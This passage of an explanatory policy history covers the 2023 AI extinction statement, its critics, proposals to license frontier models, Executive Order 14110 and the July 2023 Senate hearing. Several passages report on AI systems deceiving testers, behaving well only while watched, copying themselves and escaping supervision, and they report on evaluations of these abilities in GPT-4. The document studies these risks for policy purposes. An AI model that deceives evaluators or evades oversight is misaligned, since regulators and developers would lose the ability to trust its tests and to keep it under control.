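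The statement suggests policy only through its comparisons to nuclear war and pandemics, which governments handle differently. They try to prevent nuclear war through treaties, inspections and deterrence, and they prepare for pandemics with disease surveillance, vaccines and stockpiles. Neither approach is much like licensing a few private companies, which Altman had just proposed to the Senate. The Center for AI Safety titled its press release "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", a claim about the size of the risk, although the signatories had endorsed only a claim about its priority.

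The pause letter, published ten weeks earlier, and Altman's testimony were much more specific.

| | Pause letter, 22 March | Altman's Senate outline, 16 May | Extinction statement, 30 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | All AI laboratories | A new federal agency and the developers it licenses | Nobody named |
| What they must do | Stop training for at least six months | Pass tests and meet safety standards to get a licence | Reduce the risk |
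| Which models | Those more powerful than GPT-4 | Those above a threshold of capabilities | None specified |
| What happens if they refuse | Governments impose a moratorium | The agency withdraws the licence | Nothing |

Critics thought the statement's vagueness had attracted the executives. Meyer observed that it had hardly more nuance than the pause letter, which Altman had criticized for lacking nuance, but did not call for a pause. Meyer thought it made AI sound powerful without committing the companies' leaders to anything that might restrict them later. An essay in Undark questioned what action to mitigate extinction would look like, and predicted vague white papers, workshops and donations to computer science laboratories.

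Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and signatory who expected advanced AI to kill everyone by default, made a similar point in the statement's favour. He told Fast Company that the sentence sounds true both to people who share his view and to people who think the problem is more or less under control, and called it "a tent large enough to include me." That March he had called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, while Altman meant to carry on building, so no bill could have satisfied both men.

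The statement was vague, but legislators had other proposals to work from. Altman had described a licensing agency under oath. A week before the statement, he and two colleagues at OpenAI had proposed cooperation among the leading developers, more technical research and an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The pause letter contained the most specific demand, and no government had acted on it.

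The statement gave no evidence that its signatories agreed on any remedy. A senator drafting a licensing bill that June could cite more than 350 signatories on the danger, but little on the remedy beyond the testimony of Altman, who had not defined the tests he proposed. Signatories could still oppose particular rules. Altman had recently threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe over the European Union's draft AI law, which he thought went too far, before partly retracting the threat.

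A later statement allows a rough check of Meyer's suspicion. The Daily Beast's *'Godfathers of AI' Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* reported that in October 2025 more than 2,000 people, including Hinton and Bengio, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who had signed the 2023 statement, did not sign this one, which asked for something that would have stopped their work. They may have had good reasons for opposing a ban, and two years had passed between the statements.

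### Marketing, distraction and missing evidence

Several journalists thought the warning was good for business. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) recalled its columnist Brian Merchant's argument in March that "apocalyptic doomsaying" served the marketing strategy of someone in Altman's position. Customers may assume that a product that might end the world can do a great deal for them now. HeraldNet's comment article *We should worry more about AI's creators than AI itself* added that vague warnings work best because readers imagine the rest. It cited DeepMind, whose founders talked openly about existential danger when they first approached investors such as Peter Thiel, and got the money they needed.

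Some commentators also suspected lobbying. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz noted that the center's funding was opaque and wondered whether the campaign was linked to the executives' calls for regulation. The Los Angeles Times drew a comparison with Facebook, which had asked for regulation and was then included in the discussions when legislators wrote the rules.

These charges fit the executives much better than the other signatories. Hinton had left his job so he could speak, and McKibben had no AI model to sell. But the executives' fears were not new. Altman had written about machine intelligence as a threat to humanity's existence years before ChatGPT, and DeepMind's founders were discussing the danger before they had a product. A warning can be sincere and still help the person who gives it, and the one-sentence statement does not show which motive was stronger. The suspicion of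 lobbying is easier to test, because if it is correct, companies will support regulation in general and resist particular bills.

Others objected that the statement distracted from harm that AI was already doing. Emily Bender, a computational linguist, wrote on Twitter that people should worry about what corporations were doing in the name of AI, "not abt Skynet", the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. Meyer listed propaganda and bias among the neglected problems. IT Brew cited an analysis by the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, which found that the media were giving existential risk disproportionate attention.

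Hendrycks replied that societies can manage several risks at once, and that there was no reason why regulators could not also deal with the "urgent, ongoing harms" of AI, as STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI* reported. In principle he was right, since governments regulate both car exhausts and nuclear reactors. Attention in Congress is scarcer than he allowed, but there is little sign that warnings of extinction used it up. When Congress put new duties on private companies over AI in the Take It Down Act of 2025, it addressed a present harm, faked intimate images. Congress passed no statute on bias in automated decisions or on the risk of extinction.

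The third complaint was that nobody had shown the danger was real. Cheryl Rofer, a retired nuclear scientist, called the claim "BS" and said that global warming and nuclear weapons were "real, existing risks", according to Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023). Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told ABC News that much of the talk was "more rhetoric than grounded analysis", as quoted in the institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023). Roose also noted that researchers sometimes did not explain how AI would cause such a disaster.

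Some did explain. DW summarised four routes that Bengio had described:

- A malicious person could instruct a powerful system to do harm.
- A well-meaning person could give it a badly specified goal, which it then misinterprets.
- It could adopt a subgoal that helps it reach the goal but costs people too much.
- Systems could come under a kind of evolutionary pressure that favours selfish behaviour, as animals do.

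Bengio's account did not put a probability on any of these possible mechanisms. Hendrycks compared the signatories to nuclear scientists in the 1930s who urged caution before anyone had built a bomb. The comparison makes the case for caution about AI look stronger than it was. By 1939 physicists could measure fission in a laboratory and calculate the energy it released, whereas nobody in 2023 could calculate when a language model would become uncontrollable.

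In a paper that October, quoted in City AM's *No10*, British government scientists found "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI, but thought one highly unlikely because a system would have to outpace attempts to contain it and avoid being switched off. Hendrycks could have cited the first finding and Rofer the second. Hendrycks and Rofer disagreed mainly about who should have to prove their case, as people did over licensing. Krueger told the Canadian committee that no existing test can show a system to be safe, so waiting for proof of danger means accepting the risk in the meantime.

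### Reactions in Washington and London

When reporters asked Jean-Pierre about the statement, she replied that AI was one of the most powerful technologies of the time, and that the country had to mitigate its risks before it could seize its opportunities. On 1 June President Biden told graduates of the Air Force Academy that he had met eight leading AI scientists in the Oval Office, and that some were "very worried" that AI could "actually overtake human thinking and planning" (Washington Examiner, 2023). Biden was describing a meeting, so his remark is weak evidence that the statement had influenced him. But the White House was now publicly discussing a fear that its press secretary had laughed at that spring.

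When the extinction statement appeared, British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak shared it on Twitter and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". He had met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on 24 May and issued a joint statement with them, according to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). He told broadcasters that he had raised AI with other leaders at the G7 summit and would raise it with Biden the following week.

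Rishi Sunak's policy did not change at first. A white paper in March had left AI to existing regulators, with no new body in charge, and *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (Hayward, 2023) still described the government's approach as "keenly light touch" the day after the statement. On 26 October Sunak quoted the statement in a speech and announced an AI safety institute, according to The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023). The institute would study and test models but could not block their release. The statement was vague, so Sunak could act on it with a policy of his own choosing, and he chose a research body and no licensing law.

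### What the signatories have said since

Krueger has said the most about the statement itself. He told the Canadian committee that 2023 was a "watershed moment", but that AI companies had since become extremely powerful and so harder to regulate, and that the world was still not taking the steps it needed to. A month before he spoke to the committee, Krueger (2026) repeated the 2023 statement almost word for word in his essay *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, and added a remedy that the statement had left out, an international ban on developing more powerful AI systems.

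Hinton has since estimated a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI causes human extinction, and in 2025 Amodei gave a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly", a broader category. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) repeated both figures that September, after an Anthropic researcher's resignation post drew more than 110 million views. The article reported an online panic as millions of people discovered that leading researchers routinely debate the odds of extinction, but it did not mention the 2023 statement.

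The center had apparently not created the common knowledge it hoped for much beyond experts and officials. Its 2023 press release had cited a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans said that AI threatened humanity's future, but people can believe that without knowing that the heads of the AI companies had signed a warning about it. The center still displays the statement on its home page and now counts more than 700 signatories, still including Altman, Hassabis and Amodei.

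## The debate over licensing, summer and autumn 2023

The extinction statement proposed no remedy, but OpenAI and Microsoft had each published proposals a few days earlier. In July a group of researchers, some of them employees of the leading developers, wrote the fullest account of how licences for frontier models might work. Critics soon responded, and several of their objections would apply to any licensing law Congress might write today.

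### Three designs

Altman, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, the company's president, set out OpenAI's plan in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would outperform experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They wanted an international authority to oversee any project above a threshold of capability or computing power, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and limit how widely they released a model. Tracking computing power and energy use would help it find these projects. Companies could adopt parts of the plan voluntarily, individual countries could then legislate, and the international body would follow.

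OpenAI's authority would have had more power than the IAEA, whose inspectors check a country's stocks of uranium and plutonium against its records but cannot order a reactor to close. It would also have overseen something much harder to measure than uranium. But the three men exempted everything below the threshold from what they called burdensome mechanisms such as licences and audits, because they judged that the risks of existing systems were in line with those of other internet technologies. OpenAI was therefore not asking for licences on anything it sold at the time, as Altman had told the Senate a week earlier.

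Microsoft wanted a national system, and its plan was more practical. Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023), with a foreword by its president, Brad Smith, divided the industry into layers. Existing law would cover applications, the products that people use. Developers would need a licence from a new agency to train and release a model above a certain threshold. Microsoft proposed basing the threshold on computation at first and soon switching to capabilities. It has since adopted capability thresholds as company policy. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), it watches its most capable models for early signs of dangerous abilities and tests further when it finds them, but Microsoft itself decides what to do next.

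Operators of the data centres where developers train and run these models would need licences too. An operator would have to meet security standards and, in sensitive cases, check who its customers were, as banks do to prevent money laundering. It might also report any customer whose computing use looked like a large training run, so that the agency could find developers that had never applied for a licence.

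Microsoft stood to gain from the plan's licensing of data centres. It had built a supercomputer in Iowa, with more than 10,000 advanced graphics chips, for OpenAI's exclusive use. It would have been among the first companies able to qualify for a licence, and every developer looking for a licensed data centre would have been a potential customer. Microsoft said that developers could build their own centres if they met the same standards.

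The researchers were more cautious. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) had 24 authors from universities, think tanks, a law firm and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It argued that frontier models differ from most products in three ways: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse after release, and copies spread quickly. In February 2023, for example, Meta gave researchers access to a language model called LLaMA, and within a week users had posted it on several websites against Meta's terms.

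Anderljung and colleagues recommended that governments start with safety standards and with ways for regulators to see what developers were doing, such as mandatory reports and protection for whistleblowers. Enforcement came third, and the options included voluntary certification, an authority that could fine offenders, and licensing, which was the strictest. They thought that only the riskiest activities justified licences, and that requiring them for the models of 2023 could be excessive. They did not claim to have a definition of a frontier model precise enough to put in a law.

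They also explained why a government might license development as well as release. Thieves can steal a model before its release, employees use it internally, and some developers may never intend to sell it. The United States already has similar controls in other fields. Anyone who flies an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and submit to inspections.

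### One application, step by step

Suppose Congress had combined the Microsoft and Anderljung designs and set the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Neither design gave a figure, so this one is only an illustration. A developer plans to run 25,000 chips for 150 days, which is about 13 million seconds. Each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations per second but averages 40 per cent of that in practice. The total is

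25,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 13,000,000 ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations,

so the developer needs a licence. The agency can do the same sum before training starts.

Before training, the developer notifies the agency of the planned run, and the data centre's operator reports it separately. To get a development licence, the company must show that it can protect the model from theft, keeps a register of safety incidents and has assessed the risks of the run. Inspectors can check the first two much as they would at a laboratory or a bank. The risk assessment is weaker evidence because it relies on forecasts from smaller versions of the model.

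Anderljung and colleagues suggested another standard that an official could apply with simple arithmetic. Under it, developers should avoid large jumps beyond the biggest model already known to be safe. If that model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train and the rules allowed three times as much, the ceiling would be 9 × 10²⁵, and the agency could refuse an application to exceed it or tell the developer to train a smaller model. The agency would have to lower the ceiling as developers learned to do more with the same computation. Someone would also have to choose the multiple and decide which model counted as known to be safe.

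Developers commonly save copies of a model during training. They test these copies for dangerous abilities so that they can stop training if one appears.

Before release, the developer and outside experts, who might include government staff, would test the finished model. Anderljung and colleagues wanted the outsiders to have enough access, money and time to test it properly, and to report their findings to the regulator. The results would determine what the developer may do.

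| Result of the assessment | Example from Anderljung and colleagues | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers school-level biology questions | The developer releases it without extra restrictions |
| Nothing severe found, but significant uncertainty | An assistant that can read and summarise scientific literature as well as a person, without producing new insights | The developer releases it, monitors it closely and keeps its weights, the numbers set in training, from high-risk recipients |
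| Some severe risks, some safe uses | An assistant that helps design vaccines but could also help a pathogen escape them | The developer releases it with safeguards such as identity checks and banned uses |
| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reliably contain | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture by itself | The developer does not release it and considers deleting it |

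Only the last result would justify an outright refusal, and a real application would be harder to judge than the example in that row. In June 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described a class exercise in which students with no scientific training asked chatbots for help in causing a pandemic. Within an hour the students had the names of four candidate pathogens and advice on how to get them made. An official might have regarded that as grounds for refusal, but a mostly Stanford group of lawyers and computer scientists found substantially similar pointers by browsing Wikipedia (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*).

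Anderljung and colleagues had anticipated this by counting an ability as dangerous only if the model significantly increased the risk compared with what people could do without it. The examiner would therefore need to compare people who had the model with people who had only a search engine, and would need a figure for how large a difference was too large, which nobody had proposed.

The second row covers a developer whose tests find no severe danger but do not show that the model is safe. Under the Anderljung design, the developer may release the model with restrictions. If no clear evidence of severe risk emerges during a monitoring period, for example 12 months, the regulator could reclassify the model as posing no severe risk. A drug company whose trial is inconclusive normally gets no approval and has to run a better one. Here the developer could release the model, and the regulator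 would have to find evidence against it. That is sensible for many kinds of misuse, because millions of users will discover things that a few dozen testers missed. But the scheme would then no longer work like a licence, since the developer would not have had to prove the model safe.

After release, the developer repeats a short version of the assessment about every three months and before any large update. If the risk has risen, it tightens the safeguards or withdraws the model. It also reports incidents. Guha and colleagues pointed out that developers update their systems often and that an update can change a model's behaviour, so the regulator would need a rule for when a company must apply again. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has begun letting makers of medical devices get limited future changes approved in advance, but these devices have a known purpose, and the arrangement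 excludes changes of setting or patient group.

### Who would gain from a licence

In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) applied the phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" to the campaign for AI regulation. The economist Bruce Yandle had coined it forty years earlier to describe the support for bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists backed the bans for moral reasons, and bootleggers backed them because they sold more when the legal shops were closed. Andreessen cast the people who sincerely feared AI as the Baptists and the heads of the large AI companies as the bootleggers. He said on a podcast that big companies "basically want a government-protected cartel", as Fortune (2023) reported, and that a company would need fleets of lawyers to stay in the business. The libertarian magazine Reason (2023) added that large firms could help write the requirements and so keep out more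 innovative rivals.

Andreessen had an interest in the outcome, since his firm, a16z, invests in start-ups. Its *The Little Tech Agenda for AI* later argued that the law should regulate harmful uses and leave model development alone, which is close to what IBM had told the Senate. His interest does not make his argument wrong, though, and the licensing plans answered only part of it, by exempting smaller models. A company that can pay for 25,000 advanced chips, which would have cost hundreds of millions of dollars in 2023, can also afford lawyers. At that scale, the cost of computing keeps out far more competitors than licensing paperwork would.

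The costs could still grow once the system existed. Guha and colleagues cited a study that put the median cost of bringing a new medicine to market at $1.141 billion, which includes research as well as regulation. They also cited research linking lobbying by doctors' groups to state licensing laws in health care. But studies of previously unregulated health care occupations found that licensing had improved the quality of service, so licensing laws can protect both the public and incumbents. Yandle's phrase helps predict who will support a law, but it is little help in judging whether the Baptists are right. Anderljung and colleagues, several of whom worked for potential licensees, listed capture among the dangers of their own proposal. They suggested waiting periods before officials could join the companies they had regulated, and subsidies for smaller applicants.

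The plans dealt less well with developers who publish their models' weights for anyone to download. The recheck every three months assumes that a company can withdraw its model, but a company can't withdraw copies that other people have already downloaded. Anderljung and colleagues accepted this. They thought open models an important public good, but they wanted developers to hold back frontier models with potentially dangerous abilities until there was a safe way to deploy them. That would also reduce safety in one respect, since outsiders find faults in software they can inspect, as Guha and colleagues noted. The exemption below the threshold would have protected the open models of 2023, but not more powerful ones that exceeded it. Congress would have had to choose between requiring developers to be able to recall a model and allowing them to publish its weights.

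Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that malicious developers would ignore the requirement, and that monitoring data centres would become less useful as training got cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image-recognition system to a given standard had fallen 44-fold. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train in 2023 would cost about $2.3 million seven years later. They estimated that Falcon, one of the best open language models of the time, had cost less than $1 million to train on 384 chips over 60 days. They conceded that a licence for only the most powerful models might be easier to enforce, but said it would gain "a few years of time" at most.

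Narayanan and Kapoor also thought that licensing would concentrate the industry. If thousands of applications use one model, a single security flaw exposes all of them. If employers all screen job applicants with the same system, it may reject the same person everywhere. The companies that controlled the permitted models would have great influence over what people could say to chatbots and hear from them. The two preferred that academics, companies and non-profits all build and test advanced models.

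These two complaints are hard to combine in their strongest forms, because a licence that anyone can evade cannot do much to limit competition. A licensing law would most likely restrain established companies and miss a few determined people, as most licensing does. A delay of a few years would still have been useful to those who, like OpenAI's leaders, said they did not yet know how to make a superintelligent system safe.

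Falling costs create a problem for the threshold. Regulators who worry about a particular ability, such as help with biological weapons, have to lower it as training becomes more efficient, which brings in more and more developers. Regulators who worry about what the next and largest model will do can raise it and keep watching a handful of companies, but they then lose control of abilities that were at the frontier a few years before. Altman had told the Senate that the threshold would probably go down, while some of the Anderljung authors preferred a definition that followed the frontier upwards. No design covered the case in which both worries were justified.

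Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* made the opposite complaint, that licensing alone would not be enough to oversee large language models, especially if the government licensed only those above a certain scale of capabilities.

### Speech and borders

Americans who write software can claim the protection of the First Amendment. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who objected to a rule that he get an export licence before publishing the source code of an encryption program. The judges held that programmers use source code to exchange ideas, and that requiring a licence to publish it unlawfully restrained speech. The court withdrew the ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before they did. A second appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source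 code.

The *Bernstein* precedent would help someone who publishes a training program more than a company that releases a finished model, because people can read source code but cannot read ideas in billions of weights. The case also concerned publication, while most frontier developers sell access to a model that stays on their own servers. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a study of the legal risks of model licensing, concludes that the First Amendment may give algorithms and outputs some protection but "does not foreclose regulation". It adds that a licensing agency would need clear legal authority, and that the government would have to define when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model. If an agency refuses a release licence after a company has spent $100 million on training, the company will argue that the government has taken something from it without a fair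 procedure. These concerns call for careful drafting, but none of them prevents Congress from passing a statute.

Companies might also move abroad. Anderljung and colleagues proposed applying the rules to any model that people in the country could use, wherever its developer was. A company would then gain little by leaving unless it was willing to give up American customers. This works well for a licence to release a model but less well for a licence to train one, because a developer could train in another country and keep the model to itself. Microsoft noted that moving a model's weights across a border was trivial.

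Guha and colleagues compared the problem to chip export controls, under which manufacturers had altered their products to stay within the rules. In 2023 the United States had unusual leverage because the leading developers and chip designers were American, but that would have helped only in the first few years of enforcement. OpenAI's international authority was the only proposal that dealt with the problem directly, and it would have needed the agreement of governments that had not begun to negotiate.

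### The missing pass mark

Even a regulator with full legal authority and willing applicants would have had to know what to look for. Guha and colleagues argued that approval tests work best when they imitate the way people will use a product. Engineers design crash tests to resemble common road accidents, but a general-purpose model has no single use to imitate. The FDA approved its first device containing AI in 1995 and had approved 950 by August 2024, but each device does a defined job for defined patients. An AI agency would have had to hire scarce experts to evaluate systems that even their developers did not fully understand.

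Stanford HAI's policy brief *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (November 2023) warned that a single AI "super-regulator" would overlap with agencies that already had authority in their own fields. It recommended that companies report harmful incidents and submit to independent audits under government supervision. Those measures would teach officials about the risks without a large new staff, but they would not settle when a model is safe enough. An auditor can confirm that a developer ran the tests it promised and reported the results honestly. The auditor still needs the same standard that the licensing agency lacked to judge whether the results were good enough.

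For some dangers, researchers could imagine how to set a pass mark. For biological weapons, an agency can compare what people can do with and without the model and argue about the acceptable difference. Setting a pass mark for loss of control is harder. The tests that existed in 2023, such as the Alignment Research Center's attempt to get GPT-4 to copy itself, measured whether a model was able to escape supervision. Microsoft cited the center's findings that neither GPT-4 nor Anthropic's Claude was capable enough. Inability is a usable standard only until a model can do these things. After that, the regulator needs evidence that the model won't do them, and good behavior during testing is poor evidence, because a model capable of deceiving its testers might behave well until the test was over.

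Anderljung and colleagues called this second kind of test an assessment of controllability. They expected it to be harder than testing for abilities, and wrote that more work was needed before existing techniques could adequately reduce the risk. Their twelve-month monitoring period would not have solved the problem either, because ordinary use would expose a model that gives dangerous advice but might show little about how the model would act in a situation that had not yet arisen.

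Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, examined the comparison with medicines most closely. They thought that a simple version of approval regulation, in which a company must carry out experiments before the government decides whether to license its product, would suit frontier AI badly. Carpenter's (2024) reasons included that the product is hard to define and that the harms involve "Knightian uncertainty", which means that nobody can assign them a probability. Officials can weigh a drug's benefits against its harms because trials measure how often patients got better and how often they were hurt, but they had no such figure for the harms from loss of control.

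The companies' plans differed widely on how much certainty about safety was possible. OpenAI's leaders wrote on 22 May that making a superintelligence safe was "an open research question". Three days later Microsoft proposed that an AI system controlling critical infrastructure such as a power grid should be tested until it was "provable" that humans would stay in control at all times. Microsoft meant this for specific systems with physical safety brakes, where engineers can prove more. If an agency had demanded the same proof from general-purpose models, it would have had to refuse, until the research succeeded, every model that was able to escape supervision. That would have amounted to the moratorium that the laboratories had declined in March. If the agency had asked for less, it would have had to rely on the developer's judgement about how much less was enough. Anderljung and colleagues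 wrote that nobody should release a model whose severe risks could not be reduced with "sufficiently high confidence", but they left that threshold to be set by future standards.

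## Washington's response, June to December 2023

Washington responded to the executives' warnings in three ways. The White House negotiated promises from AI companies and then issued an executive order. Blumenthal and Hawley held two more hearings and published a plan for a licensing body. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer, who controlled which bills reached the floor, organised a series of private forums. Only the executive order put a new legal duty on frontier developers that year, which was to report to the government.

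### Promises to the White House

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The eight commitments covered safety, security and trust, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). The companies promised to test new models for dangers before release, using both their own staff and outside experts, and to share what they learned about risks. They also promised to protect their models' weights, encourage outsiders to report flaws, develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and pictures, and publish reports on what their systems could and could not do. The last two commitments were to research risks such as bias and to use AI on society's greatest problems, according to ANSI (2023), the institute that coordinates American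 technical standards.

Meta signed the White House commitments, although none of its leaders had signed the extinction statement. Signing did not require a company to believe that AI might kill everyone, and the commitments added little to what the signatories were already doing. The most important one was to conduct "internal and external red-teaming", which means attacking a system to find out how people could misuse it. Many AI companies already did this, according to WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023). The companies did not say what result would count as a failure, or what they would do about one. A company could test a model, learn that it gave useful help with a biological weapon, and release it anyway without breaking this commitment.

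The promises to test also applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market, such as GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same subjects came into force. No agency supervised the commitments, and there was no set penalty for breaking them. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, which might cover an outright lie about testing, but it would have struggled to prove that a company had tested too little, because nobody had defined how much testing was enough.

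On 12 September eight more companies signed the White House's voluntary commitments, including IBM and Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI. *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments "an important bridge to government action" and said that an executive order was on its way. Officials had also been talking about bipartisan legislation since July, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*.

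### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October. Most of it instructed federal agencies on subjects such as discrimination, jobs and the government's own use of AI, but Section 4.2 applied to the frontier developers.

A president can impose duties on private companies by executive order only if a statute already gives him the power, and Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950. Presidents have used this law mostly to make manufacturers fill defence orders first, but it also lets the government demand information from companies to judge whether industry can meet the country's defence needs. Anyone who wilfully refuses can go to prison for up to a year, so the reports were compulsory, unlike the promises companies made in July.

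Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to start requiring the reports. The text in the Federal Register (2023) applied to companies developing "dual-use foundation models", or intending to. Biden defined these by what they could do, such as making it much easier for people without expertise to build biological weapons, or evading human control by deception. Companies had to tell the government about:

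- any training that was under way or planned, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers
- who owned the finished weights, and how they kept them safe
- the results of their red-team tests, including tests of whether the model helped with biological weapons, found and exploited flaws in software, or could copy itself

The last test was the one that the Alignment Research Center had tried on GPT-4.

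Officials could not tell from a definition like that which companies had to report, so the order also set interim thresholds based on computation, which the Secretary could change. A model counted if its developer used more than 10²⁶ operations to train it, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Anyone with a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. A cluster counted if it was in one data centre, had fast connections between its machines and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second.

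These thresholds did not always catch the same people. The imaginary licence applicant with 25,000 chips, whose training run came to about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, would have to report its model. Each chip can do at most 10¹⁵ operations per second, which gives the cluster a theoretical maximum of

25,000 × 10¹⁵ = 2.5 × 10¹⁹ operations per second,

a quarter of the threshold, so nobody would have to report the cluster. The owner would need 100,000 such chips before the second rule applied. At full speed, a cluster that size would pass 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at around 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold for models, so the order probably covered no general-purpose model on sale when Biden signed it. Altman had told the Senate much the same about his licensing scheme.

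The reporting requirement gave the government no power to block a model's release. Biden told the Secretary to require "information, reports, or records", and a company complied by handing them over, however alarming they were and whatever the model had scored. The part of the Defense Production Act that Biden relied on is about collecting information, so a permit that the government could deny would have needed a new statute. Officials who read a worrying report could have asked the company to hold the model back or looked for another law that applied, as the Commerce Department did with export controls in June 2026.

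The order did start work on the missing safety standards. Biden gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming, and told the Energy Department to build tools for testing whether models could help with nuclear, chemical or biological threats. He also used a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, to have the Commerce Department propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. Microsoft had suggested in May that data centres report large training runs, whether or not the customer was foreign.

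Anderljung and colleagues had wanted governments to have roughly this kind of report before trying licensing. After several years of such reports, officials would have known far more about which results were normal and which were alarming. But President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

Opponents also disliked the legal basis. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, stressed that Biden had taken his authority for the testing and reporting rules from a Cold War law about national defence. Congress had steel mills in mind when it passed that law in 1950, and a chatbot company is very different. But a model that helps people make pathogens is a defence matter by any ordinary meaning of the word, and the government was asking only for information.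 The objection would have been much stronger if the government had tried to license models under the same law.

### Three scientists before the subcommittee

Blumenthal and Hawley held their next hearing on frontier AI on 25 July, four days after the first companies made their commitments. The Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript lists five senators as present, compared with thirteen when Altman testified. Blumenthal thanked the president for the commitments but called them "unspecific and unenforceable". In May he had warned that companies' scientists would easily outmanoeuvre a new agency. By July he had concluded that the country needed one, and he wanted it to fund research into countermeasures against systems that escape human control.

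The witnesses were Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. All three had signed the extinction statement, and they were much more specific than Altman about what might go wrong. Amodei said that Anthropic had spent six months studying with biosecurity experts whether AI could help people misuse biology. He said that some steps in making a biological weapon depend on knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks, and that existing AI tools could fill in some of these steps, "albeit incompletely and unreliably". He thought a straightforward extrapolation suggested a substantial risk that AI tools would fill in all of them within two or three years. The forecast might have been wrong, but unlike Altman's testimony, it specified a mechanism and a date.

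In his opening statement, Amodei asked for something close to a licence, though he didn't use the word. He said new models should have to pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" before their public release, with outside bodies and government security experts carrying out some of the tests. He added that the science of testing was in its infancy, and that it was hard to detect all of a system's bad behaviour without first releasing it widely, when wide release was what created the risk. He later told Blumenthal that if nobody could measure the danger, the whole regulatory apparatus would be "a rubber stamp". He wanted Congress to fund NIST and a national research computing programme while it wrote the rules.

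Bengio asked for licences for both people and organisations, independent audits, and limits on systems that posed unacceptable risks. He wanted governments to act within months. He said the right regulation might reduce the probability of a rogue AI by a factor of about 100, which he called his own calculation but did not explain. He was also worried about companies publishing their models' weights. Training a leading model cost about $100 million, but somebody who downloaded one could cheaply adapt it to produce propaganda. As an immediate fix, he suggested stopping companies from releasing the weights of more large models, which very few companies could build at the time.

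Russell supported licensing and a national agency too, but he added a remedy that depended less on predicting what a model would do. If a system broke certain rules, for example by defaming a real person or helping terrorists build biological weapons, the government would force its maker to take it off the market until the maker had shown that the system would never break them again. He also wanted a compulsory kill switch for systems that broke into other computers or copied themselves.

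Russell argued that the threat of a permanent recall would force companies to spend some of their own money on understanding how their products worked. He had seen estimates that investors were putting about $10 billion a month into start-ups pursuing general intelligence, far more than any agency could spend on making it safe. Recalls also avoid much of the difficulty of setting a pass mark, since an official has to show only that the system broke a rule. But a recall comes only after someone has been harmed, which is tolerable for defamation and much less so for a pandemic.

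Marsha Blackburn asked Russell whether the industry was mature enough to regulate itself, and he said no. Amodei, whose company had signed the White House commitments the previous Friday, told the senators that "private action is not enough."

Hawley instead questioned Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic, which press reports put at $300 million and at least 10 per cent, and about where the industry got its chips. He said the true nightmare was AI under the control of two or three corporations. He also promoted the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which he and Blumenthal had introduced a few weeks earlier. The bill would have stopped AI companies from using Section 230 to defeat lawsuits, but it would have required nothing from developers before someone was hurt. Hawley had proposed a similar right to sue to Altman in May, and he called the bill the first bipartisan Senate effort to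 put safeguards around AI development.

### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

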